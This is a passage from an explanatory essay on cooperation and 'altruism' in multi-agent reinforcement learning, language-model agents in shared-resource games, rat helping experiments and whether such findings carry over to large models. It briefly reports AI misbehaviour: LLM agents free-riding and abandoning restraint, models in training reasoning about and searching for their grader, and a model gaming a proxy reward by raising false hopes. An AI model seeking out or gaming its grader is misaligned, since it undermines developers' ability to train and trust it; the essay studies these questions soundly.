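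In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably there, while the other eleven depleted most of the map. It had a reason to leave apples on the trees because it would eat the next crop itself. Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam again and added walls. The easier a region was to defend, the more unequal the harvest became. On one map, where a single region was more productive than the rest, the other agents never caught up with the one that first learned to exclude them.

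The fighting that preserved the apples was itself a social dilemma. The researchers compared policies that used the beam with policies that didn't. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group would have earned the most if seven agents had not used it.

### Meeting strangers

All of these agents played with the partners they had trained with, so they may only have adapted to one another's habits. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tests for this. Researchers can train agents in one of its worlds for as long as they like, then test them in the same world, where some of the players are held-out partners, agents they have never met. The trained agents do not learn during the test.

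The developers trained these strangers to behave in particular ways, for instance by rewarding some for cleaning the river in Clean Up. Some tests add a few strangers to a group of the agents being tested, and others place a few of those agents in a group of strangers. The 2021 version had 21 worlds and about 85 tests.

The team tried three learning algorithms, training each agent for a billion steps. For most worlds, they trained a selfish version and one in which the group shared its rewards, which is an extreme way of writing concern for others into the objective. The table gives the average points per trained agent for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best average score. In this prisoner's dilemma, eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two players interact, the tokens they hold determine their payoffs.

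| World | Partners | Selfish | Reward-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | Training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| | 4 strangers who clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| | 3 strangers who never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| **Commons Harvest, open field** | Training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | 2 strangers who overharvest and fire | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| | 6 strangers who overharvest and fire | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| **Commons Harvest, walled rooms** | Training partners | 99.4 | 26.1 |
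| | 12 strangers who fire | 81.2 | 4.7 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| | 2 strangers who defect | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| | 7 strangers who cooperate | 21.3 | 6.0 |

In Clean Up, groups of only selfish agents earned no reward because none of them kept the river clean. With the same policies, they earned 280.5 each when four unfamiliar agents cleaned it. The reward-sharing agents had learned to clean, but they earned 85% less when three of the seven agents in their group were free riders.

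In Commons Harvest, adding walls reversed the ranking of selfish and reward-sharing agents. In the open field, the selfish agents overharvested and earned 16.3 each, while agents moving at random earned 30.0. The selfish agents could also fire a beam, but it did not help them as it had helped Perolat and colleagues' agents. In the walled version, a single agent can defend a room and keep its future apples, so even a selfish agent benefits from harvesting less now. The selfish agents earned almost four times as much as the reward-sharing ones in this version, and they lost little when unfamiliar agents arrived.

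Leibo and colleagues attribute the reward-sharing agents' losses to overfitting. These agents had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. This explains the fall from 18.6 to 6.2 in the prisoner's dilemma but not the similar fall among seven strangers who cooperated. Perhaps the agents had come to depend on their training partners' particular habits. The team trained each version only once per world, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

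Melting Pot's main score counts only what the trained agents earn. A selfish agent that joins seven cooperators and exploits them scores highly, and the developers describe this in their notes as rational in that situation. A high score shows that an agent can look after itself among strangers, which may or may not involve cooperating. The developers suggest measuring the strangers' earnings as well. On average, strangers earned more with reward-sharing agents than with selfish ones, so the reward-sharing agents' training benefited others, often at the agents' own expense.

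In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 tests, and trained each version three times. Again, only reward-sharing agents did significantly better than random in Clean Up, although selfish agents did better on average across all the worlds. In one test of a cooking game, an agent moving at random outscored every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent strangers.

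The scores could also mislead. In a game called Coins, all the algorithms appeared to do well because the scale ran from the worst agent's score to the best agent's, and the random agent did terribly. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

Twenty-three teams entered a later contest, and the organisers tested their agents in 51 unseen scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its results in scenarios that required different kinds of cooperation. The highest-scoring entries tended to do well where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better at cooperating. According to the organisers, the winner used a hard-coded policy written for the specific worlds. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams aimed for scenarios in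 which cooperation brought little advantage.

### Language models in a changing orchard

Melting Pot changes the partners but keeps each world's rules the same as in training. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) changes the rules as well, and tests language models instead of agents trained in the grid. Its new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest have random layouts and hidden rules.

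In OpenCleanup, an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order to make one that cleans a particular kind of waste. There are more than 57 million possible sets of recipes. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine how many points it is worth and how soon another grows in its place, and there are more than 60 million possible combinations. The rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps, so an agent can apply what it learns in early trials to later ones.

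At every step, each model receives a written description of what its agent can see and replies with one action. It keeps notes and condenses them into a short list between trials. The agents can't send messages to one another, and they are told that only the apples they eat themselves count towards their score.

The researchers tested eight models, each in teams of five copies, on three sets of hidden rules per world. They measured how widely a team shared the cleaning by

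1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₅²)

where each s is one agent's share of the work. This "effective number of cleaners" is 5 if all five do the same amount and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5.

This number fell over the trials for seven of the eight models, all except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning the recipes. A falling number can mean that the agents are dividing the work sensibly, so the researchers also looked at total cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept total cleaning high, and their returns held steady or rose. Four other models, including both from OpenAI, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

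In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 made it last longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Claude more often waited until an apple was worth the most, and it left some on the trees to help other apples regrow. Knowledge of the rules does not explain the gap, because agents running Claude and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had each discovered 76% of the payoffs by the last trial. The DeepSeek agents still earned only 8.9 points per agent.

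The Claude agents showed less restraint as they gained experience. From the third trial on, almost all of them noted that holding back did not benefit them, because the others would strip the apple patches anyway. All the agents were copies of the same model. Each could see apples disappearing but could not propose a rule or promise to follow one.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had in that team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its earnings fell to the others' level. A clean river helps the group even if only one agent cleans it, but another agent can eat any apple that one leaves.

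### What the agent contributes

The ranking of these models is uncertain because each world had only three sets of rules. The contrast between the two teams is more informative, because Claude had the same instructions in both but lost its restraint when its partners changed. Together with the Melting Pot results, this suggests that cooperativeness is not a fixed trait of an agent. Adding walls to the training world can lead a selfish agent to harvest with restraint. A generous agent can also end up with less reward than its selfish counterparts when it is placed with six unfamiliar agents.

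Results also depend on the agent. In the same orchard with the same scoring, a team of Claude agents earned about a third more than the next best team. Learning ability matters too, as the effect of network size in Gathering and Wolfpack shows. But in the reinforcement learning experiments, the agents were trained only to pursue their own reward, and that reward accounts for both cooperation and aggression. Wolves hunted together when the bonus made it worthwhile, and apple gatherers attacked each other when removing a rival left more apples for the attacker.

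Self-interest could also explain much of Claude's cleaning in the mixed team, even though it kept working while others profited. Guo and colleagues ran further teams of GPT-6-Luna, telling some agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a single group-minded agent among four selfish ones earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish team. An agent that expects no others to clean the river may do best by cleaning it, even if it cares only about its own apples.

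## Do the words "empathy" and "altruism" fit what was measured?

If a river-cleaning agent were called "the altruist", readers would probably not ask whether it was acting out of self-interest. Several teams use names like this for their agents and methods, so it is worth checking each name against what the team measured.

### A program called UNDERSTAND

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked this habit fifty years ago. Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A computer carries out the same instructions whatever their name, so the name is no evidence that the program understands anything. A researcher who uses it is assuming what he ought to prove, and in McDermott's words he "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to name the main loop G0034 instead, and then to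 see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the passage and takes its title from McDermott's phrase for such names. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later counted their lure among the common fallacies in thinking about AI. (After all this, McDermott added that most AI workers were responsible people who did good work.)

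We can try his substitution on a sentence by Franzmeyer and colleagues about the helper that kept the leader from its apple: "the altruistic agent actively blocks the entry to the hallway". If we replace "the altruistic agent" with "G0034", the sentence describes an obstacle. Franzmeyer and colleagues themselves call such blocking the opposite of altruistic behaviour. They use "altruistic" as the name of a role, regardless of what the agent does.

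Researchers can reply that a name like "empathy" only credits a source of ideas or abbreviates a definition. Physicists use "work" in a technical sense without misleading anyone. Several of the papers support this reply. Bussmann and colleagues call their method "loosely inspired" by empathy and the golden rule, and they describe the imaginary swap of places as a "rough computational abstraction". They also separate understanding another's situation, which they call empathy, from deciding what to do about it, which they call ethics. In their program, the swap handles the understanding and the selfishness parameter handles the decision. Yoshida and Man introduce an "empathy-like mechanism" and define both of its forms by what the agent observes and what enters its drive.

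The reply works as long as the authors keep to their definitions, which a reader can check by substituting the definitions into the claims. Yoshida and Man report that helping appears only with affective empathy. Under their definition, this means the possessor feeds its partner only when its own reward depends on the partner's energy, which is true but not very surprising. They also write that empathy can be learned, but the only part the possessor learned was how to read expressions. Their abstract ends with agents that learn to "feel as they feel", but none of their definitions covers feeling.

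### Detecting an agent and caring about it

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, use "empathy" in another sense. They want a system that can watch a scene, work out which parts of it are agents, and reconstruct those agents' policies. Most methods for inferring what an agent wants start from a record of its observations and actions, but this system has only the changing scene.

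Kuhn and colleagues borrow an idea from psychology, that people understand others by running their own decision-making as a model. They tested it in a grid of 15 by 15 squares:

1. They train one agent to collect three pieces of food, and a second agent, the expert, to reach the lower-left edge.
2. They give the observing system a copy of the food collector's networks, as a starting guess about how agents behave.
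3. The system watches the expert at work while a decoy wanders around at random.
4. At each step it estimates how much an agent like itself would value the result of each possible action, turns those values into probabilities, and predicts what the grid will look like next.
5. Training improves the predictions. Penalties discourage the system from straying far from the food collector's networks and from spreading its bets over many actions.
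6. The system then plays the expert's game itself, using the values it has inferred.

Over five runs, the system learned to score far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the expert. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that it must have distinguished the expert from the decoy, since it learned to imitate the expert despite the decoy. They did not measure this directly. They also report no run that began with an untrained agent's networks, so the experiment does not establish that experience of acting helped. Yoshida and Man ran that kind of control with an untrained decoder, and the result surprised them.

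In their introduction, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that an agent with this ability could merge its own policy with the policies of those around it, which would give it, "so to speak", a "propensity to care" for others. They have not yet built the function that would take both policies and return a joint one. That function could give the other agent's aims a large weight, no weight or a negative one. The same ability would also help a predator, which does better if it can tell prey from blowing leaves and predict where the prey will run. Kuhn and colleagues describe their task as "purely epistemic", meaning that it concerns only what the system knows. They therefore tested a form of cognitive empathy, and any caring would have to come from the merging function.

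*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on brain research which found that people who have done extremely altruistic things show more overlap between their neural responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less. The researchers trained models to have similar internal activity when processing inputs about themselves and inputs about others, then tested whether the models deceived less. They called the trained quantity "self-other overlap", which describes what they computed and would pass McDermott's test. The word "Honest" in the title is more ambitious, because the main test measures only which of two rooms a model recommends to a burglar.

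The table sets the five papers side by side.

| | What the team measured | Main term | What the team claims | Limits the team admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bussmann and colleagues** | Steps survived, cats harmed, equality of battery shares | Empathic | Less selfish settings can reduce harm and improve sharing | Hand-coded swap, only one other agent, much work needed for real tasks |
| **Yoshida and Man** | Steps for which both agents survive, how often food changes hands | Cognitive and affective empathy | Prosocial behaviour emerges when agents read others' emotions and share them | Agents must be alike, and one unexpected result needs more study |
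| **Franzmeyer and colleagues** | The leader's success | Altruistic | Agents can behave altruistically without knowing others' goals | No guarantee of serving the leader's goals, and some settings obstruct it |
| **Carauleanu and colleagues** | Rate of deceptive responses, difference in internal activity | Self-other overlap, honest | A significant step forward for AI safety | Simplified text scenarios, a small simulated world, no adversarial tests |
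| **Kuhn and colleagues** | Score when imitating another agent | Artificial empathy | A step towards detecting agents without supervision, and eventually towards alignment | One decoy, a fully visible grid, a hand-picked starting agent |

Most of these teams state the limits of their work frankly, and Bussmann and colleagues are also careful in their claims. The loosest wording tends to be in the abstracts and introductions, which are the parts most people read.

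None of the measures in the second column is a measure of motive. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe altruistic behaviour as behaviour *intended* to benefit others, but they score the helper by how well the leader does. A helper that stood on the door switch for an unrelated reason, such as a reward for occupying that square, would get the same score. Biologists have argued for fifteen years over a similar problem with animals.

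### Why does a rat free its cage-mate?

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason published an experiment on helping in rats, which Science in the Classroom's *Rats to the rescue!* reproduces with notes. The researchers housed rats in pairs for two weeks, then shut one of each pair in a narrow restrainer and left the other free in the arena around it. The free rat could release its cage-mate by tipping over a heavy door, which took most rats about a week to learn. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats were opening the door regularly. In the control groups, where the restrainer was empty or held a toy rat, 5 of 40 did.

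The team then offered some rats a second restrainer with five chocolate chips inside. The rats opened both restrainers about equally fast and left an average of one and a half chips for the cage-mate. Rats with no cage-mate present ate nearly all the chips.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that a free rat acts to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". The act is altruistic in the stronger sense only if the rat is trying to end the trapped rat's distress. A rat that opens the door to end its own distress still helps its cage-mate, as a person might comfort a crying baby to get some sleep.

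Rats may also open the door because they like company, an explanation that doesn't involve distress. To test this, the 2011 team had the trapped rat escape into a separate compartment. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cage-mate but stopped when the restrainer was empty. However, all nine had first learned to open it in the ordinary arena, where the freed rat joined them.

In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues at American University argued that the rats were seeking social contact (American University, *Are Rats Empathetic?*). When they repeated the experiment, rats did not learn to release a cage-mate into a separate space unless they had already been trained to open the door. Trained rats also kept performing the response after it had stopped working, which looks more like a habit than an attempt to help.

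The same group also questioned whether the trapped rat minds being in the tube. It reported that freed rats often went back in, and suggested that they had first fled the tube only because it was new. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues later locked hamsters in a tube and found that they kept entering it afterwards (*No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, 2024).

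An experimenter can separate concern from sociability by offering the rat contact with a companion whichever option it chooses, and varying only the companion's distress. Researchers at American University built a maze in which a rat could free either a companion in a pool of water or one in a dry box. The rats chose the companion in the pool, but they also preferred the pool when there were no companions, so their choice wasn't clear evidence of empathy. Heslin and Brown (2021) also offered rats contact on both sides, and found no preference for helping.

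An experimenter can also remove the contact and keep the distress. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), including Ben-Ami Bartal, used a perforated divider to keep the two rats apart after the release. Five of eight rats learned to free a cage-mate, four of eight to free a stranger of an unfamiliar strain, and none of eight to open an empty restrainer. In a further group, 31 of 56 rats became regular openers. When the researchers suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, rats became less sociable but did not stop freeing others.

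This is the best evidence so far that something other than contact keeps rats opening the door, and it contradicts the American University finding that untrained rats do not learn to open it. But the divider was transparent, the rats could still see and smell each other, and the two laboratories used different doors. In their review *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026), Newen, Griem and colleagues treat the question as open. They doubt that more rat experiments will show that rats are either fully empathic or not empathic at all. They propose instead describing each species by a profile of abilities, including how well an animal registers another's feelings and situation and how flexibly it responds.

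Opening the door may be too little evidence of an animal's motive. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* lists four possible reasons for it: a wish to help, strong attachment, anxiety about the cage-mate's distress, and a wish to stop the distress signals. The paper recommends testing separately whether the animal recognises distress, and watching what happens after the release. One of the mutant strains in the study freed cage-mates and then attacked or ignored them.

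### Controls that a simulation makes possible

A gridworld experimenter can settle several of these questions directly.

| Possible explanation | With rats | In a gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| **The helper wants company** | Put up a divider, though the rats may still see and smell each other | Check the reward for anything that depends on nearness, or remove the partner once it has eaten |
| **The helper has a habit from earlier training** | Train new rats, which differ from the first ones | Train an identical copy from the same random starting point without the earlier phase |
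| **The partner is not in need** | Judge from its calls and movements | Read the partner's state from the program |
| **The helper takes no notice of the partner's need** | Compare different sessions or different animals | Replay the same moment and change only the partner's state |

Researchers cannot replay a moment with an animal such as a rat, because it remembers the first attempt. Rodent researchers can come closest by controlling the partner. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* proposes robotic mice for helping tests, but the helper would still be a live mouse with its own history.

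The term "affective empathy" fairly describes how Yoshida and Man trained the affective possessor in their food-sharing task, but it describes the trained agent poorly. The possessor's network receives only the possessor's own energy level as input. The partner's energy affects the reward during training, but the finished policy receives neither the partner's energy nor the reward. If the experimenters stopped training and replaced the partner with an empty box, the possessor would keep passing food to the box just as often. American University's rats similarly kept working a door that freed no other rat. Newen and colleagues hold that empathy requires, at minimum, that an animal registers another's emotional state and that its behaviour depends on this. The trained affective possessor fails that test even if a low energy level counts as an emotional state. This criticism does not apply to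 the possessor with full empathy, because it takes its partner's energy as an input.

To decide whether a trained agent is altruistic, we can ask whether its partner's welfare counts towards its reward directly, or only because a healthy partner brings it something else. This is more useful than calling every trained agent selfish because it maximises its own reward, since the word "altruistic" could then never distinguish one trained agent from another. In Yoshida and Man's open field, for instance, either agent might later need the other to rescue it. An experimenter could test whether this matters by letting only one agent have accidents and seeing whether the other, which would never need feeding in return, still feeds it.

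A gridworld could even separate the two halves of the phrase about distress. Suppose the possessor judges its partner's hunger from its expression, and the designer adds a curtain that, when closed, makes the possessor's drive as low as if the partner were well fed. Closing the curtain would lower the drive immediately, without a trip for food, so training would probably produce a possessor that closes it and lets its partner starve. A designer who wanted the possessor to keep feeding its partner would have to calculate the drive from the partner's true energy, whether or not the possessor could see it. With the curtain open, possessors with either kind of drive might behave identically.

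### Inferring altruism from behaviour

Reading the reward is no help when nobody knows it, as with people or with an agent that someone else trained. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out when an observer can recover altruism from behaviour alone. They assume that each agent acts on

own private reward + λ × average private reward of the others

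where λ is the agent's level of altruism. A selfish agent has a λ of 0, an agent with a λ of 1 values others' welfare as much as its own, and a negative λ means that the agent gains from others' losses. This is a functional definition of the kind McDermott could accept, because the number may turn out to be zero.

A small example shows the difficulty. It leaves out most of their mathematics and assumes that the observer already knows what a meal is worth to each partner. Agent A can eat a meal or pass it to agent B, who would gain 10 points from it. Let x be A's private reward for passing minus its private reward for eating. A might dislike losing the meal, which makes x negative, or it might enjoy the handover for some reason of its own. The total advantage of passing is x + 10λ. A chooses better actions more often, though not always, and passes with probability

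1 / (1 + e^(−advantage))

Suppose A passes 88% of the time. The advantage must then be 2, so x + 10λ = 2. That is one equation with two unknowns, and many kinds of agent satisfy it. Now pair A with agent C, who is less hungry and would gain only 4 points from the meal. The advantage of passing becomes x + 4λ, and the candidates no longer agree:

| Candidate | λ | x | Passes to B | Passes to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
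| **Spiteful, but loves handing things over** | −0.5 | 7 | 88% | 99% |
| **Selfish, and enjoys handing things over** | 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| **Moderately altruistic, gives something up** | 0.5 | −3 | 88% | 27% |
| **Fully altruistic, gives up a lot** | 1 | −8 | 88% | 2% |

If A passes to C 27% of the time, then x + 4λ = −1. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 6λ = 3, so λ is 0.5 and x is −3. This means A cares about its partners and gives something up when it shares. An observer could not have established this by watching A with B alone, however long they watched. A second partner who also gained 10 points would not have helped, because the observer would only have got the first equation again.

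In the full problem, the observer doesn't know the partners' rewards either, and actions have consequences many steps later. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing a single group leaves private rewards ambiguous, even if the observer already knows everyone's altruism. They also prove that the observer can recover each agent's λ exactly, and its private rewards up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups whose other members act differently enough to change the results of the agent's own actions. If the groups are pairs, three agents are enough, with A paired with B, A with C, and B with C.

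The proof assumes that agents choose in the way described above and that the observer knows how consistent they are. Villin and Dimitrakakis also developed methods that estimate the most plausible rewards from limited data. They tested these on randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, scaling the error so that random guessing scores 1. With the same total amount of data, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 from several groups and 0.352 from only one. The gap was smaller for another of their methods, which had errors of 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one, although it did less well with four players.

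They also simulated a kitchen in which two of three chefs worked each shift. The chefs were indifferent to one another or slightly hostile. The researchers used the best method to infer what each chef privately wanted from their behaviour in all three pairings, then built an artificial partner whose altruism could be set to any level. They built another partner using an existing method and data from only one pair. When they raised that partner's intended altruism, the chef working with it did no better and sometimes did worse, because the existing method had counted part of the chefs' hostility as something they privately wanted.

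All these simulated agents obeyed the model's assumptions, including that agents know one another's private rewards, that each agent has the same λ towards everybody, and that an agent's private reward for an action doesn't depend on its partner. Real animals and people often violate these assumptions. Suppose A is completely selfish but likes B's company and dislikes C's, so that x is 2 with B and −1 with C. A will pass to B 88% of the time and to C 27% of the time, and the observer will conclude that A's λ is 0.5. The rat researchers' dispute about social contact would arise again in this form if a free rat simply preferred some companions to others.

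## Which properties could carry over to large models?

Even if an observer establishes that an agent in a grid values its partner's welfare half as much as its own, that may not tell us anything about a large model. Biologists face a similar problem when they test a chemical on rats to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel wrote about such inferences in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott reviews the book with research on language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

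### How rats can stand in for people

The easiest policy is to assume that a finding in one population holds in another unless someone knows a reason it shouldn't. Steel calls this simple induction. As Trott points out, this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, because we can't name relevant differences we don't know about.

Checking that the same mechanism operates in both populations would be better, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study rats because they can't run the experiment on people, and if they knew enough about the mechanism in people to be sure it matched, they wouldn't need to study rats.

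Steel proposes comparing the two populations only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that would change the result, a method he calls comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. Feeding aflatoxins to people would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The rat is therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers concluded this without following the whole process in people.

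Steel's method is to check whether a gridworld agent and a large model differ at a stage that the particular finding depends on. A general comparison is not much use, because the two differ in almost every respect.

### Four kinds of finding

Gridworld experiments produce findings of four kinds, and each depends on different things.

| Kind of finding | Example | What a large model would have to share |
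|---|---|---|
| **A fact about incentives** | Walls around part of an orchard make it pay to leave apples for later | The payoffs |
| **An effect of an objective** | A possessor feeds its partner when the partner's hunger counts in its own reward | Training on that objective, with some way to measure the other's welfare |
| **An effect on internal representations** | Training makes a network's activity more alike for itself and for others | Representations that respond to the training in the same way and survive later training |
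| **A learned policy** | A possessor carries the food five squares to the left | The grid |

Facts about incentives depend least on who is playing. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whether the player is a table with 600 rows or a language model. We can therefore predict which behaviour will spread if developers train or select models by their scores. A language model may still act differently, since it may misread the payoffs or pursue something other than a high score.

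The payoffs themselves can change, though, often because of new technology. Steel cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. Farmers could now grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first almost everyone was better off. But the first crop had to be harvested quickly to make room for the second, and landowners found that renting combine harvesters worked better than hiring labourers. Rich farmers had previously held feasts for the whole village, paid bonuses at harvest and made allowances for tenants after a bad season, partly to be sure of finding workers, and they now had less reason to do so. Someone who studied the village before the project could have correctly concluded that generosity benefited rich farmers, but that conclusion would have been wrong a few years later. Large models could have a similar effect in any workplace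 where people treat one another well partly because they need one another's labour.

Learned policies are the least likely to carry over because they are tied to their grid, and they can fail even on that grid. In Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma, the reward-sharing agents lost two-thirds of their points when two unfamiliar defectors joined the game.

Objectives and representations are harder to judge, so it helps to go through the mechanism using Steel's method. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the program identifies the partner, reads its energy level and converts that number into reward, which is then used to train a network from scratch. A large model could differ at each of these steps.

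### Who is affected, and how are they doing?

The food-sharing world contained one other agent, which the designers had identified in the code. When a model drafts a letter refusing an insurance claim, the letter affects the claimant, the claimant's family, the insurer and the other customers whose premiums pay for claims. If the training objective counts only the insurer and the claimant, the model gets no reward for considering the others. The mechanism could work exactly as it did in the grid and still produce a model that treats some people badly. An experiment with two agents cannot reveal this problem because it has no third party for the objective to omit.

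Measuring welfare is also much harder outside a gridworld. Yoshida and Man's possessor either was given its partner's exact energy level or could learn to interpret its partner's expression by using its own. A large model can't learn about a claimant's money troubles in either way, so it has to rely on what people have written. The claimant may be too proud or too angry to describe the situation accurately.

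A large model might still recognise need better than the possessor did, since it has read so much about people in trouble. But recognising need did not make the possessor share. To reproduce the sharing, developers would need to include the claimant's welfare in the reward, so they would have to find out how the claimant fared after the letter arrived, perhaps months later.

Developers can use a stand-in that is easier to measure than the real goal, but training then improves the stand-in and may not serve the goal. This is why the helper trained to increase its leader's options blocked the way to the leader's apple. If the stand-in were the claimant's reply to the letter, a model might score well by raising false hopes of an appeal.

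### What supplies the reward?

In the grid, a formula supplies the reward. Large models get theirs from several sources, including automatic checks on code or mathematics, people's ratings, and other models that judge answers against written principles. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic published such principles for its Claude models in 2023, drawing on its own research, the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. It later made "character training" a separate stage, in which researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

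Developers can also directly reward something close to moral behaviour. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations designed to bring out traits such as honesty, universal fairness and concern for human welfare, including when the model was under pressure or had competing incentives. OpenAI found evidence of broad benefits. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results with one open model but got much weaker results with others.

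A large model can be trained on an objective that mentions other people's welfare, but the link between the objective and the welfare differs from the one in Yoshida and Man's experiment. Their possessor got its reward only if its partner's energy went up, and it could not merely appear to feed its partner. When a judge scores a model's answers, the reward depends on how considerate an answer looks to the judge.

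A large model can also think about what is judging it. Schoen, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that in some training environments models reason about a "grader" and go looking for it, apparently without any particular human in mind. The possessor had no concept of a grader and nothing to gain from having one, so it could not earn reward this way.

### Would overlap between self and other last?

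The possessor kept acting as if it cared about its partner's meals because those meals kept producing reward. Self-other overlap, a method proposed by Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, acts on a network's representations rather than its reward. If a model represents others much as it represents itself, the goals it has learned for itself may extend to them. In an online exchange with Marc Carauleanu, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that ordinary reinforcement learning would undo this.

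Byrnes considered an agent that learns a value for each situation, meaning the reward it expects to follow. It values eating a cookie at 10, and eating one does bring a reward of 10. It values seeing Joe about to eat a cookie at 2, only because the overlap makes the two situations look somewhat alike. Joe eats his cookie and the agent gets no reward. The learning procedure treats the 2 as a mistaken prediction and corrects it:

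new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining value, which falls from 2 to 1.8, then to 1.62. After ten trials it is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7. After thirty it is below 0.1, and the agent is practically indifferent to whether Joe eats.

Carauleanu replied that the overlap might survive when little is at stake, because a small disappointment might not trigger a correction if the agent stood to gain more than it lost by taking the risk. He was fairly uncertain about this. He also thought the human brain probably has some way of protecting overlap from being unlearned, since overlap is useful and evolution would have favoured whatever preserved it. He suggested that the brain might tolerate more risk in its empathic responses and leave some failed predictions uncorrected, but he had no detailed model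 of how this would work.

Byrnes also believes that the brain has special machinery here, so the two disagree less about people than they first appear to. He argued that researchers need to find out what that machinery is. If overlap in humans lasts only because something protects it, copying the overlap into an artificial network without that protection would copy the wrong part.

The formula suggests two ways to protect the value. The first is to make Joe's cookie bring a reward of 2, so that the prediction is right. Yoshida and Man did essentially this when they put the partner's hunger into the possessor's drive. The second is to keep the overlap training running. If a separate step after each trial moved the value about a tenth of the way back towards 2, it would settle at roughly 1. Bussmann and colleagues' robot was protected in this second way, because the program repeated the imaginary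 swap throughout training.

If the overlap were so complete that the agent couldn't tell Joe's cookie from its own, the two events would share one value, which would settle around 5 if the events were equally common. This agent would never become indifferent to Joe, but it would have trouble feeding itself. Any task that requires the agent to know whose cookie is whose will make the two representations diverge again.

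Byrnes's argument assumes an agent that stores values and corrects them, and many developers train large models differently. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It keeps no running estimate of what Joe's cookie is worth. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what happens to a trait under training that shifts probability between responses in this way:

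change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step changes that response's probability. Suppose half of a model's responses are considerate, and a step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance of s and ω is 0.05, and the considerate share rises by the same amount, from 50% to 55%. Biologists call this relationship the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

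The equation gives a less pessimistic answer than the cookie example. If considerate responses score the same as others, the covariance averages zero and consideration does not systematically fade. It declines if it lowers reward. It can also spread without being rewarded, if it tends to appear in responses that score well for another reason. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They first demonstrated it with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where a trait that did not affect the reward rose or fell according to its correlation with the quality that did. They then rewarded a small language model for correct arithmetic and tracked how much a user's wrong hints swayed its answers. The equation closely matched the changes they measured.

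Traits inside a network are harder to follow because further training may move the pattern that represents a trait, so a measurement that worked before might miss it afterwards. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers above the one they were measuring. A developer training a whole model could not do that, so a drop in measured overlap could mean that the overlap has gone or that it has moved.

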